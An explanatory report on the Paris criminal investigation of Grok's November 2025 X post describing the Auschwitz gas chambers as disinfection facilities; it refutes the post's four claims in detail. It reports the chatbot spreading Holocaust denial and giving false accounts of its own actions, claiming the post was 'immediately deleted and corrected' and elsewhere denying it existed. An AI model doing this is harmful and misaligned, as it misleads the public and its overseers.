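# The French investigation of Grok's post denying the Auschwitz gas chambers

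## Grok, X, Holocaust denial and the French criminal process

On 17 November 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, posted a reply in French that described the gas chambers at Auschwitz as facilities for disinfection rather than mass murder. Two days later the Paris prosecutor's office added the post to a criminal investigation of X it had opened in January 2025. Investigating judges took over the case in May 2026. In late August prosecutors were still pressing the judges to make Elon Musk, who controls X, a formal suspect, and no court had ruled on the post.

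### Grok and its owners

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company that Musk founded in 2023. It generates written answers using a large language model, a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text. People can use Grok privately in a chat window or publicly on X, where a user mentions @grok in a post or reply and the chatbot's account answers underneath, where anyone can read it. Grok may read the thread, meaning the post and the replies beneath it, before it answers. The Auschwitz post was one of these public replies, which matters legally because French law punishes Holocaust denial expressed in public.

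X Corp runs X, the social network called Twitter when Musk bought it in 2022. In March 2025 xAI acquired X Corp, and a new company, X.AI Holdings Corp, became the parent of both. It was still their parent when Grok published the Auschwitz post. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later bought xAI. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated summary of a Wired article, dates the purchase to February 2026. An Associated Press story that Newsday carried in May also describes SpaceX as X's parent company.

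In a statement of 7 May 2026, the Parquet de Paris (2026) named as suspects X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI, the three companies behind Grok and X on the day of the post, together with Musk and Linda Yaccarino, a former chief executive of X. SpaceX is not among them. By contrast, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X Corp in November 2026 over sexualised images generated by Grok, as Le Fil IA reported. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the post, so her link to it is unclear. However, the investigation covers much else, and the prosecutor did not specify which suspect should answer for which offence.

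### Auschwitz, Zyklon B and Holocaust denial

Auschwitz was a complex of camps that Nazi Germany ran from 1940 to January 1945 near the town of Oświęcim, in occupied Poland. Birkenau was its largest camp and the site of most of its gas chambers. The Germans deported about 1.3 million people to Auschwitz and murdered about 1.1 million of them. Around a million of the dead were Jews; the others included Poles, Roma and Soviet prisoners of war. The SS, the Nazi organisation in charge of the camps, sent most Jewish deportees from the trains to the gas chambers without registering them as prisoners.

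The poison in those chambers was Zyklon B, a commercial pesticide. It came in sealed tins of absorbent material soaked in hydrogen cyanide, which turned to gas once the tin was open. Camp staff fumigated clothing and barracks with it to kill the lice that carry typhus, and from 1941 the SS also used it to murder people in closed rooms. Deniers take the real delousing, which was done in other rooms, and falsely present it as the purpose of the rooms where the SS killed people. Grok's phrase, as translated in the story in Newsday, was "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus".

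Holocaust denial is the false claim that the Nazi genocide of the Jews did not happen or has been greatly exaggerated. The historian Henry Rousso introduced the French term, *négationnisme*, because deniers preferred to call themselves revisionists. Historians do revise their accounts of the Holocaust and argue about, for example, when the Nazis decided to kill the Jews and how much Hitler directed in person. Deniers start from the conclusion that the killing did not happen and discard any evidence that contradicts it.

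Holocaust deniers usually target the gas chambers because rooms equipped to kill hundreds of people at a time cannot be explained as a hardship of war, the excuse available for deaths from hunger or typhus. Without the gas chambers, Auschwitz could be presented as a harsh labour camp that suffered an epidemic. Deniers also exploit the fact that the SS burned records and blew up the Birkenau crematoria before abandoning the camp. Even if there had been no gas chambers, there would still have been a genocide, since German units and their helpers shot around two million Jews, most of them in the occupied Soviet Union. The claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection dates from the killings themselves, when SS men told people at the doors that they were going in to shower and be disinfected.

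### How a French criminal case proceeds

A case usually begins when someone sends a report or a complaint to the public prosecutor, who decides whether to investigate. The case against X began with two complaints in January 2025, one of them from Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). A victim can also go directly to an investigating judge, though normally only after the prosecutor has dropped an ordinary complaint or left it unanswered for three months. Victims of press offences, which in France include Holocaust denial, do not have to wait.

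If the prosecutor decides to go ahead, the usual first stage is a preliminary investigation (*enquête préliminaire*), in which police officers or gendarmes collect evidence under the prosecutor's authority. Some steps, such as certain searches without the occupant's consent, need permission from a separate judge. *Article 75-3 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*, translated by French Business Law, sets an ordinary time limit of two years from the first act of investigation, which the prosecutor can extend once, by up to a year, with written reasons. In the X case the preliminary stage lasted about sixteen months, so the time limit did not require the prosecutor to end it.

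Investigators can question a suspect at this stage in a voluntary interview (*audition libre*). The person is not in custody and may stay silent or leave at any time. Police cannot bring anyone to the interview by force. Answering the summons is still compulsory, according to *What is a free hearing of a major suspect?* by Service-Public, the French government's public information service. Musk and Yaccarino both received a summons for 20 April 2026, and neither came.

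At the end of a preliminary investigation, the prosecutor can drop the case, use an alternative to prosecution, send a suspect directly to court or ask for a judicial investigation (*information judiciaire*). A judicial investigation is compulsory for the gravest offences, which French law calls *crimes*, such as murder. It is optional for the middle category, *délits*, which includes contesting crimes against humanity, so the prosecutor could choose whether to ask for one over the Auschwitz post.

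An investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*) leads a judicial investigation, or several do in a complex case. They can take up a case only at the prosecutor's written request, which sets out the offences to investigate and may identify suspects. They need a further request from the prosecutor to pursue any new offences they discover. Service-Public's *Judicial information (preparatory investigation)* explains that they can order searches, wiretaps and expert reports, confront witnesses with one another and issue warrants. Expert reports could matter a good deal in a case about software. The judges must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt.

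The prosecutor remains involved at this stage. Investigating judges must ask for the prosecutor's opinion before most of their decisions, but they are free to reject it. French prosecutors work in a hierarchy under the minister of justice, although since 2013 the law has barred ministers from giving them instructions in individual cases. Investigating judges have no such superior. Who is in charge may therefore matter to anyone who suspects political motives behind the case, as Musk has said he does.

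The next step is the decision whether to place a suspect under formal investigation (*mise en examen*), which only a judge can make. Article 80-1 of the code of criminal procedure, as reproduced by the law institute IEJ Dijon, requires serious or consistent evidence making it plausible that the person took part in the offence, as its author or as an accomplice. The judge must ordinarily question the suspect first, after sending a summons between ten days and two months ahead. For suspects who do not appear, the Parquet de Paris asked the judges to issue a warrant that would itself count as placing them under formal investigation.

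If the evidence falls short of the test, the judge can make the suspect an assisted witness (*témoin assisté*), who has access to the case file and a lawyer. The Ministère de la Justice (2026) notes that an assisted witness cannot be sent for trial. Musk, Yaccarino and the three companies would therefore have to be placed under formal investigation before they could be tried under this procedure. In late August 2026 the request concerning Musk was still open. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for his formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September.

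English has no good equivalent for *mise en examen*. The European e-Justice Portal's *My rights during the investigation of a crime* translates it as "being charged", and the Associated Press wrote that French prosecutors were "seeking charges". A British or American reader will take a charge to mean that the authorities have finished investigating and want a trial. In France, the investigation continues after a *mise en examen*, and the suspect gains the right to see the case file, ask the judge to hear a witness or order a report, and challenge the *mise en examen* before the investigating chamber of the court of appeal. The judge can also restrict the suspect's movements or, in serious cases, seek their detention. According to Service-Public, none of this is a finding of guilt.

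When the judges consider their work complete, they notify the prosecutor and the parties, who have three months to comment if no suspect is in detention, and then a further month to respond to one another. The judges then either send the case for trial or dismiss it (*non-lieu*). They dismiss it if the facts do not amount to an offence, if nobody can identify who committed it, or if the evidence against the suspects is insufficient. Any of these grounds could apply to text generated by a chatbot. If the judges find enough evidence against a suspect for a *délit*, the criminal court (*tribunal correctionnel*) tries the case, and only that court decides on guilt.

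A judicial investigation can take years. The law sets an expected length of one year for a *délit*, but after that a suspect can only ask the judges to finish, and they can refuse.

### The case was criminal before May 2026

The case was already criminal before it moved from a preliminary to a judicial investigation in May 2026, but several news reports wrongly described that step as the moment it became so. Davies (2026), in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* for Euronews, wrote that Paris prosecutors had escalated their investigation "to a criminal probe", and Quartz (2026) reported that it had been "upgraded to a criminal investigation". The two kinds of investigation differ in who directs them, but both are inquiries into criminal offences, as the EU's French-language guide, the Portail e-Justice européen's *Mes droits pendant l'enquête et l'instruction*, explains.

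Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) correctly reports that investigating judges had taken charge. It also notes that Musk had complained of a "politically motivated criminal investigation" the previous July, ten months before the supposed upgrade to a criminal investigation. Hendrix also describes the investigation as criminal in July 2025.

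The mistake probably comes from the word "judicial", which sounds to an English-speaking reader like a new kind of case rather than a new person in charge of an existing one. Prosecutors were treating the Auschwitz post as a suspected crime within two days of its appearance. The mistaken version has them adding the post to a regulatory inquiry, with the matter becoming criminal only six months later.

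## What Grok posted about Auschwitz, and how it was withdrawn

Grok's Auschwitz post appeared on Monday 17 November 2025, in a thread where X users were asking it about standard claims of Holocaust denial. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported for the broadcaster Euronews, in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, that the thread was beneath a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier and neo-Nazi militant, whom they did not name. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) described that post as being about a French neo-Nazi, which may just be a looser account of the same thing.

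Euronews' video version of the fact-check, *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* (2025), described the account that prompted the reply as one that "peddles anti-Semitic claims and praises Hitler". The user asked whether the gas chambers had started out as disinfection facilities to control infectious disease. The question already included the deniers' explanation, and Grok endorsed it. Euronews paraphrased the question instead of quoting it, so it is hard to tell how strongly the user pushed for that answer. Neither Euronews nor The Jewish Chronicle reported any request that Grok play a role or argue a case.

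### The text of the reply

English translations of the reply differ slightly. Most of the French original survives in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X*, a joint statement of 20 November by the French human rights league (LDH) and the anti-racism association SOS Racisme.

Grok's post opened with the claim that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria "do indeed show facilities designed for Zyklon B" disinfection against typhus, in The Jewish Chronicle's translation. The SS had put its main gas chambers at Birkenau inside the crematorium buildings, so this was also a claim about the gas chambers. The word "indeed" signals agreement with the person asking.

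The reply then claimed that the ventilation suited disinfection "rather than mass executions". The gas chambers did have ventilation systems, but the reply misrepresented their purpose as harmless.

The third claim concerned traces of cyanide in the ruins, which Grok called "infimes" (translated as "minimal" by Euronews and "minute" by The Jewish Chronicle). The reply described these traces as compatible with decontamination "mais pas avec des gazages homicides répétés" (but not with repeated homicidal gassings). This is the most direct denial in the text, because it rules out the murders rather than only proposing another use for the rooms. The reply cited "controversial independent analyses" but named none. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien traced the myth largely to the Leuchter Report, a discredited work of Holocaust denial.

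In its last claim, Grok called the accepted history of the gas chambers a "narrative" that persists because of "laws suppressing questioning, one-sided education and a cultural taboo". This kind of argument is hard to answer on its own terms, because anyone who accepts it can count every school lesson and every conviction of a denier as further proof of suppression. Grok was also attacking, on a service available in France, the type of law that the Paris prosecutor would apply to the post two days later.

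All four claims are false. The reply was calm and technical, with no insults or praise for the Nazis, unlike the posts praising Hitler that Grok published in July 2025. A reader who knew little about Auschwitz could have mistaken it for a summary of expert findings.

Some reports made the post sound cruder than it was. The Jewish Chronicle wrote that, according to Grok, the gas chambers were used to disinfect people who were already dead, but the passages it quoted don't mention bodies. heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* summarised the post as stating that the mass murder had not happened at all. The quoted words imply that there was no mass murder in the gas chambers, but they don't make the broader claim. Such differences could matter in a criminal case about a text, and the French wording is a safer guide than any paraphrase.

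### The reported lists of Jewish public figures

Euronews described a series of replies in the thread, but the others are much less well documented than the Auschwitz post. The most serious allegation is that Grok's French-language posts also "listed Jewish public figures". Adamson (2025) reported this for the Associated Press in *France moves against Musk’s Grok chatbot after Holocaust denial claims*, attributing it to officials. The Independent's copy of the story, Adamson (2025), *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*, carried the same words at 14:43 GMT on Friday 21 November.

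A fuller Associated Press version, which Newsday carried, has almost the same opening sentence but omits the lists. It looks like a later edition, although the agency attached no correction or explanation. None of the three versions reproduces a list, names anyone on one or describes the question that led to it. That context would matter, because a list of Jewish Nobel laureates is a common encyclopedia entry, while a list of Jews in the media, produced for someone who praises Hitler, would be a familiar form of antisemitism. Until someone publishes the text, the lists remain an allegation by unnamed officials, which the Associated Press seems to have dropped.

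### A million views and the Auschwitz Memorial's challenge

The post spread widely before it was removed. AFP's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that it was still visible at 18:00 GMT (19:00 in Paris) on Wednesday 19 November and had a million views. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, and can count the same person more than once, so a million views does not mean a million readers. Some views probably came from people who looked for the post after hearing about the scandal.

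By the end of that day, the Auschwitz Memorial, the museum on the site of the camp, had also objected. Its X account published a screenshot of the reply with the comment: "We remind @grok that denying the Holocaust violates the regulations of @X." The Memorial cited SS documents, the testimony of survivors and other witnesses, and photographs taken by the camp resistance. It also responded to the point about ventilation, explaining that the systems removed the hydrogen cyanide so that the chambers could be aired quickly after each killing.

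The Memorial called the denial of the gas chambers "a disgraceful assault on the memory" of the victims and a slap in the face to the prisoners who had risked their lives to document the crimes. It addressed these criticisms to Grok itself, and heise online wrote that the Memorial "engaged in a back-and-forth with the text generator". The company is responsible for enforcing X's rules, but the Associated Press found no clarification from X alongside the chatbot's later replies.

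The original post is gone, but there is little doubt about the wording of its main claims. Engadget's *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok* noted that the Memorial had taken a screenshot of the post before it disappeared. The two French associations also quoted the French text in their statement the next day.

### When the post disappeared, and who removed it

The firmest evidence of when the post was deleted is that AFP saw it still online on Wednesday evening. Grok had published it on Monday, so it was at least 42 hours old by then. The Jewish Chronicle and Engadget both reported that it was online for three days. Counted from Monday, that points to deletion on Thursday 20 November, but it could also mean late on Wednesday if Monday was counted as the first day. On Friday the Associated Press reported that Grok's later posts described the reply as deleted. A deletion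 between Wednesday evening and Thursday fits all of these reports, but none of them gives an hour.

They also do not identify who deleted it. Staff at xAI are the most likely candidates, because CBS News reported in July that the team behind Grok had deleted several antisemitic posts. Moderators at X or an automated system responding to user complaints could also have deleted it.

The reason for the deletion is just as unclear. By Friday French ministers had reported the content to the prosecutor, and the authorities had referred it to a national police platform for illegal online material. Someone at the company may have deleted it in response to one of those reports, the Memorial's post or the press coverage. The order of events matters legally because a host's liability can depend on when it learned of illegal content and how quickly it then acted. A deletion log would show when the post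 was deleted and possibly who deleted it, while the correspondence between X and the French authorities might show why.

### Grok's conflicting explanations

Meanwhile, users were asking Grok about the post and getting conflicting replies. One reply, quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, stated that "the Holocaust's reality is indisputable". It cited Nazi records, eyewitness accounts from survivors and perpetrators, the Allied liberation of the camps, and "forensic evidence including Zyklon B residues in gas chamber ruins". The Auschwitz post, published within days of this reply, had used the same residues as evidence that the killings did not take place. As quoted, neither the post nor the reply named a study.

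The Jewish Chronicle called the "indisputable" reply an apology, but the quoted sentences contain no apology and don't mention the earlier Auschwitz post. They give accurate history, condemn denial in general terms, and call for a focus on facts.

The Associated Press found several other replies about the post in which Grok described its earlier answer as wrong and deleted, and cited evidence that the SS had murdered more than a million people at Auschwitz. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien found replies elsewhere on X denying that Grok had ever made the claim. That denial is not credible, given the Memorial's screenshot, AFP's sighting of the post and the associations' quotation from it.

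The most detailed explanation was a reply in German, which Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien dated to "the next day". That would be Tuesday 18 November if they were counting from the Auschwitz post. The reply said the statement about the crematoria was false and attributed it to "an anomalous glitch in an early output", caused by unfiltered training data. It added that the output "was immediately deleted and corrected".

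AFP's report shows that the last part is untrue. If the German reply dates from Tuesday, the post was still online when Grok described it as deleted, and it stayed online for at least another day. If "the next day" refers to a later date, the post may have been deleted by then, but not immediately, because it had already been on X for most of two days or longer.

The rest of the German explanation is harder to test. Training data could well have contributed, since some of the web text used to train language models contains Holocaust denial. But the same could be said of almost any offensive output from almost any chatbot, and it does not explain why this reply was wrong when other replies from Grok that week were accurate. The militant's thread, the wording of the question and xAI's instructions to the chatbot are also possible causes, and the German reply mentioned none of them. The phrase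 "early output" has no clear meaning for an answer Grok published in November 2025, about two years after its launch.

### Why a chatbot's explanation is not a record

These contradictions are less strange given how a chatbot answers questions about itself. Each time a user mentions Grok, the software assembles an input, which can include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the thread, the user's question and sometimes search results. The model then generates a reply one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to what is likely to follow the input and the reply so far. When a user asks why an earlier answer was wrong, the model generates its explanation in the same way.

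The model has no record of its previous replies unless xAI supplies one. If the earlier post appears in the thread or in a search result, the model can process the text, much as any user can read it, but it has no record of the computation that produced it. It also cannot look up who deleted a post unless its operator has connected it to a system that holds that information.

In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, described language models as "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word". He was discussing the July incident and how models handle their instructions, and some researchers would find his description too dismissive of what current models can do. That dispute doesn't affect the point about explanations, because even a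 model that could report accurately on its own workings while answering would have no access to a separate run from the previous Monday.

The input also largely explains why the replies differed. A hostile question with a screenshot tends to prompt an admission, while a question from a user who assumes the screenshot is fake may prompt a denial. Chatbots also usually choose among likely words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The phrase "immediately deleted and corrected" reads like a company's statement after an embarrassing mistake. A model that has processed thousands of such statements can easily produce another, whether or not anyone has deleted anything.

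Grok's replies after its earlier scandals were also unreliable. In July, according to CBS News, Grok blamed an antisemitic post on "an earlier model iteration". Several times, Grok also acknowledged misidentifying the person it was attacking, then repeated the error, sometimes in the same conversation. Its first-person statements do not reliably indicate a settled position either. In May, as Futurism reported, Grok posted "I'm skeptical of these figures" about the six million Jewish dead, but in November it posted "I reject denialism outright".

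A chatbot's explanation is sometimes correct, because the model can find a company's statement through a search and repeat it, or the company can put the facts in the system prompt. The explanation then has value only because it repeats what the company said. Readers cannot tell the chatbot's posts from the company's by the account name, because xAI has also used Grok's account for its own announcements. In July, it used the account to tell users that it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The November explanations were replies to individual users, and the press treated them as the chatbot's output. They are not evidence of what xAI knew or admitted.

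On Friday 21 November, the Associated Press asked Grok about Auschwitz, and its answers appeared historically accurate. xAI may have changed something, but it is equally possible that the reporters asked neutral questions outside the militant's thread and would have received accurate answers on Monday as well. To find out which, someone would have to run the same version of the model on the original input, ideally many times, and count how often it produced denial.

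For that, an investigator would need records that the company may hold but the public cannot see. The most important is a log of the complete input the model received, including any posts from the thread and search results that the software had added. The investigator would also need the exact version of the model, the settings that control randomness, the system prompt in use at the time, and the output before and after any filtering, with time stamps to connect all of this to the post. A separate record of the deletion would need to show when it happened, which account or program carried it out, and any complaint that prompted it.

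Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then published antisemitic posts. The timing does not prove that the instruction caused them, but it is a good reason to check the wording in force on 17 November. Czopek could cite the July instruction because xAI had made its prompts public, but only the company's internal records can confirm that a published prompt was the one Grok was using when it replied.

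X and xAI did not provide any of this in the days after the post. Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, and X had not responded to The Guardian when Engadget wrote its report. The Jewish Chronicle's article of 26 November, nine days after the post, quoted Grok, the Memorial and the prosecutor's office but nobody from either company. By contrast, xAI said after the May incident that it had quickly fixed the problem, The Independent reported, and in July the team behind Grok apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior". The only explanations of the Auschwitz post in the press that week came from the chatbot. The Paris prosecutor's office told AFP that it would analyse how the AI worked as part of its investigation.

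## Why the post's claims are false

All four claims in the Auschwitz post repeat arguments that Holocaust deniers have used for decades. Historians and chemists have answered each of them. A judge in London also examined most of these arguments in 2000, after the British writer David Irving sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for calling him a Holocaust denier. *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited* (Gray, 2000) sets out each side's case about Auschwitz, followed by the judge's own assessment.

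### The plans of the crematoria

Grok's claim that the plans "do indeed show" disinfection facilities has no basis in the surviving drawings of the Birkenau crematoria. According to Gray, the drawings do not label any room in these buildings as a gas chamber for fumigation. Deniers argue that the drawings show ordinary morgues and ovens, and that any mention of gas in the SS's paperwork refers to delousing. No drawing labels a room as a gas chamber for killing people either, but Fritz Ertl, an architect at the camp, later testified that his superior had told him not to refer to gassing.

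Historians have the drawings because the SS overlooked the construction office, about 300 yards from the commandant's archive, when they burned the camp's records. Robert Jan van Pelt, an architectural historian who testified for Lipstadt, used the office's files to trace how the SS adapted crematorium 2 from a place to store and burn corpses into a place to kill people.

In the first design, corpses went down a slide into the cellar. Late in 1942 the architects removed the slide, moved the entrance to the street side and added a staircase. Carrying a stretcher down these stairs would have been extremely awkward, but living people could walk down them. In a drawing dated 19 December 1942, they also changed the door of morgue 1, a cellar room, to open outwards. Van Pelt explained that people dying inside would have crowded against the door, and their bodies would have blocked it if it opened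 inwards. Gray found the redesign "powerful evidence" that the SS meant to gas living people there.

The finished building had an undressing room and a gas chamber in the cellar, a lift for corpses, and ovens on the ground floor. The SS forced a group of prisoners, the *Sonderkommando*, to drag the bodies out and burn them. One of these prisoners, Henryk Tauber, described the building to Polish investigators after the war, and his account closely matched the blueprints.

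The construction office's letters are more explicit than its drawings. On 29 January 1943 its head, Karl Bischoff, referred to a *Vergasungskeller*, or gassing cellar. In March he pressed for delivery of a gas-tight door with a rubber seal and a spyhole of 8-millimetre glass. Another letter that month discussed heating morgue 1, which would make the room worse for storing corpses but would make Zyklon B release its gas faster.

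Irving suggested that the SS had been building a room to fumigate corpses and objects, or an air-raid shelter. Gray rejected both ideas. Fumigating corpses would not require a spyhole or an undressing room. A shelter there would have been about a mile and a half from the SS barracks and far too small for the prisoners, whom the SS were unlikely to protect anyway.

The evidence for the Zyklon B openings differs from building to building. The Auschwitz Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that plans of some buildings show them. The drawings of crematoria 4 and 5 include small windows, 30 by 40 centimetres and above eye level. A *Sonderkommando* prisoner saw the SS drop the pellets through these windows. The drawings of crematorium 2 show no openings in the roof of the gas chamber. Van Pelt thought the architects had made these drawings before the SS decided to use the room for gassing.

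Historians rely on witnesses and photographs as evidence of the openings in crematorium 2. Michał Kula, a prisoner who worked in the camp's metal workshop, testified that the workshop had made wire-mesh columns to hold the pellets. Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Day 10 Transcript* records that van Pelt described in court a chimney-like device on top of each column. JTA reported that he also presented an SS photograph from February 1943 and an American aerial photograph from 1944 as evidence of the openings. Irving disputed both photographs, and the judge agreed that they were hard to interpret.

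The roof collapsed when the SS blew up the building, but researchers have since located the holes in the ruins. The American chemist Richard Green mentions their study in a report for the Court of Appeal, where Irving was trying to overturn the judgment (Green (2001), *Report of Richard J. Green, PhD*).

The SS also kept an inventory of the rooms it used for disinfection across the whole camp complex. Paweł Sawicki, a spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the complete list, dated 30 July 1943, does not include the gas chambers. All four Birkenau crematoria were standing by then, so the SS had no obvious reason to omit their gas chambers if these were used for disinfection. The real delousing rooms were simple spaces in places such as the laundries, the hospital and the stores of stolen belongings. The inventory contradicts Grok's explanation, though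 it cannot show what the gas chambers were for.

The deliveries of Zyklon B are weaker evidence. Van Pelt calculated that fumigation could account for at most 9,000 of the roughly 12,000 kilograms that Auschwitz received in 1943. He thought the rest was more than enough to kill the estimated 250,000 Jews whom the SS gassed there that year. The calculation depends on assumptions about how often the SS fumigated the camp, and Gray accepted that delousing might explain the quantities. Delousing does not explain the wording of some shipping documents as easily. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, these documents described the Zyklon B as "material for the resettlement of Jews" or as intended for "special treatment".

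### Why the gas chambers had ventilation

Grok's second claim was that the ventilation in the crematoria suited disinfection better than mass killing. Germar Rudolf, a German chemist convicted of Holocaust denial, argued instead that the ventilation of morgue 1 was far too weak for either purpose. He calculated that the room's air changed about ten times an hour, and cited wartime advice recommending about seventy for professional delousing chambers. By his own figures, the room fell well short of the standard for the use Grok attributed to it.

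The Auschwitz Memorial pointed out in its reply to Grok that ventilation let the SS clear the gas quickly after each killing. The prisoners who removed the bodies also had gas masks, and the SS did not need to meet any workplace safety standard.

Green tested Rudolf's objection using Rudolf's own figure of 9.94 air changes an hour. If fresh air mixes evenly with the air in the room, each complete change leaves about 37% of the gas. The concentration after *t* hours is then

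C(t) = C₀ × e^(−9.94t)

where C₀ is the concentration when the fans start. From 1,670 parts per million, it falls to 61 after twenty minutes and 12 after half an hour. People can tolerate about 50 parts per million for half an hour to an hour without serious effects. Even from 10,000 parts per million, Green calculated that the level would drop to 13 within forty minutes.

Air doesn't mix perfectly in real rooms, and the bodies would have reduced the volume of air and obstructed its flow. But the estimates leave a wide margin for error, and some evidence suggests that the fans were more powerful than Rudolf assumed. The fans do not prove that the SS gassed people, since ordinary morgues also need ventilation. Green accepts this and points to the spyhole and the undressing room as evidence of intent.

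### The Leuchter Report and the cyanide residues

The third claim, about cyanide, looks the most scientific of the four. Deniers argue that if the SS had gassed hundreds of thousands of people, the gas chamber walls would contain more cyanide than the walls of the delousing rooms, but tests find much less. The argument comes from Fred Leuchter, an American who advised prisons on execution equipment. In 1988 Ernst Zündel, a Holocaust denier on trial in Toronto for spreading false news, paid him $35,000 to examine the gas chambers. Irving and the French denier Robert Faurisson helped recruit Leuchter.

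Leuchter spent three days at Auschwitz and Birkenau, chipping pieces from the walls without permission. He took 31 samples from the crematoria and a control sample from a delousing room with blue stains on its walls. He told the American laboratory testing the samples that they concerned a workers' compensation case, according to Green's *The Chemistry of Auschwitz*. The control sample contained 1,050 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. The others contained no detectable cyanide or a few milligrams per kilogram. Leuchter concluded that the rooms in the crematoria could not have been execution gas chambers and attributed the small traces to fumigation of the buildings, much as Grok did in 2025.

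Leuchter called his work an engineering report, but his only degree was in history. In 1991, facing trial in Massachusetts for practising engineering without a licence, he signed a statement admitting he had never been registered as a professional engineer. The way he took his samples, rather than his lack of credentials, made his measurements nearly useless.

James Roth, the chemist who managed the laboratory, later explained in an interview that cyanide reacts mainly at the surface of a wall and probably penetrated no more than 10 microns, a tenth of the width of a human hair. Leuchter had supplied lumps ranging from the size of a thumb to half the size of a fist, without marking which side had faced the room. The laboratory broke them up with a hammer and tested the fragments, diluting any cyanide from the surface with masonry that the gas had never reached. Roth compared this to analysing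 the paint on a wall by testing the timber behind it.

Roth estimated that the crushing had diluted the cyanide by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. That seems too high for lumps of this size. If all the cyanide lies in the outer 10 microns of a piece 3 centimetres thick, crushing the piece dilutes it about 3,000 times. Green also doubted the figure of 10 microns, because some of the blue stains in the delousing rooms go deeper. If the cyanide had penetrated one millimetre, crushing would dilute it about 30 times. Even this would be enough to turn a clear result into a faint one, and Green upheld Roth's basic objection.

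The control sample differed from the others mainly because delousing rooms were exposed to much more gas than the rooms used to kill people. Dilution does not fully explain the difference, since the control sample presumably went through the same crushing. Killing lice takes much more cyanide than killing people, but Leuchter assumed that killing people would take at least as much. Jewish Virtual Library's *Zyklon B* gives up to 16,000 parts per million for as long as 72 hours for delousing, compared with 300 parts per million for about 15 minutes to kill people. Irving accepted in court that Leuchter had made this mistake.

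The SS probably used more than the minimum lethal concentration. Figures on PHDN, a French website that documents and rebuts Holocaust denial, suggest that they poured enough Zyklon B into crematorium 2 to reach several times that concentration. But the longest delousing cycle, at 72 hours, lasted nearly 300 times as long as a 15-minute gassing, and the delousing rooms were used far more regularly. One would therefore expect little residue in the gas chambers if the SS used them to kill people. Grok had this backwards when it treated small traces as a sign of disinfection.

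The blue stains add to the difference. They are Prussian blue, an iron-cyanide pigment that hardly dissolves in water and can remain in a wall for decades. Cyanide produces it only under certain conditions, and PHDN notes that several attempts to create it by exposing building materials to hydrogen cyanide failed. Cyanide that does not turn into Prussian blue washes away much more easily. By 1990 the ruins of the Birkenau gas chambers had stood in the open for 45 years, and Polish chemists estimated that rain had rinsed them with the equivalent of a column of water at least 35 metres high.

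### The Kraków study of 1994

Those chemists worked at the Institute of Forensic Research in Kraków, whose predecessors had found cyanide at the camp in 1945. That December, Jan Robel reported cyanide in 7.2 grams of material scraped from ventilation covers found in the ruins of crematorium 2. Hair from the camp also tested positive. After the publicity around the Leuchter Report, the Auschwitz museum asked the institute to test for cyanide again. The first new samples, taken in early 1990, again revealed cyanide in crematorium 2, as UPI (1990) reported that November.

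The institute's director, Jan Markiewicz, and two colleagues then carried out a larger study (Markiewicz (1994), *A study of the cyanide compounds content in the walls*). They took chips and scrapings of about a gram or two each from the ruins of the gas chambers, the delousing rooms and, as controls, living quarters elsewhere in the camp. Deniers had attributed the cyanide traces in the gas chambers to a single fumigation of the whole camp during a typhus epidemic. If they were right, the living quarters should have contained similar traces.

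The team measured the cyanide by microdiffusion. Inside a sealed dish, acid releases the cyanide from the sample as a gas, and an alkaline solution absorbs it. They chose conditions that would leave any Prussian blue intact, because they considered the pigment an unreliable sign of exposure. The method could detect as little as 3 or 4 micrograms of cyanide per kilogram.

Samples from the remains of all five crematoria with gas chambers, four at Birkenau and an older one in the main camp, contained cyanide. The highest reading from a gas chamber was 640 micrograms per kilogram, in crematorium 2, and the highest from a delousing room was 900. Samples from the living quarters contained none. Leuchter's laboratory had not reported amounts below 1 milligram (1,000 micrograms) per kilogram, so a test like his would have missed all of these traces.

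The readings varied greatly, even within one building. Van Pelt considered those from crematoria 4 and 5 unreliable, because after the demolition nobody could be sure where each brick had come from. The study was designed to establish whether the gas chambers had been in contact with cyanide at all, and the clean controls make it fairly clear that they had. It is a poor guide to the total amount of cyanide in each kind of room, because the chemists excluded Prussian blue. Deniers object that this exclusion made the delousing rooms look more like the gas chambers than they really are. The evidence that people died in the gas chambers comes from the plans, the SS's letters and the people who were there, since chemistry alone cannot show it.

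### Laws, taboos and the freedom to investigate

Grok's last claim was that the history of the gas chambers survives because laws, schools and a taboo prevent people from questioning it. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien counted at least 14 EU countries that make Holocaust denial a crime, including France and Germany. But investigators had collected most of the important evidence more than forty years before France passed its law in 1990.

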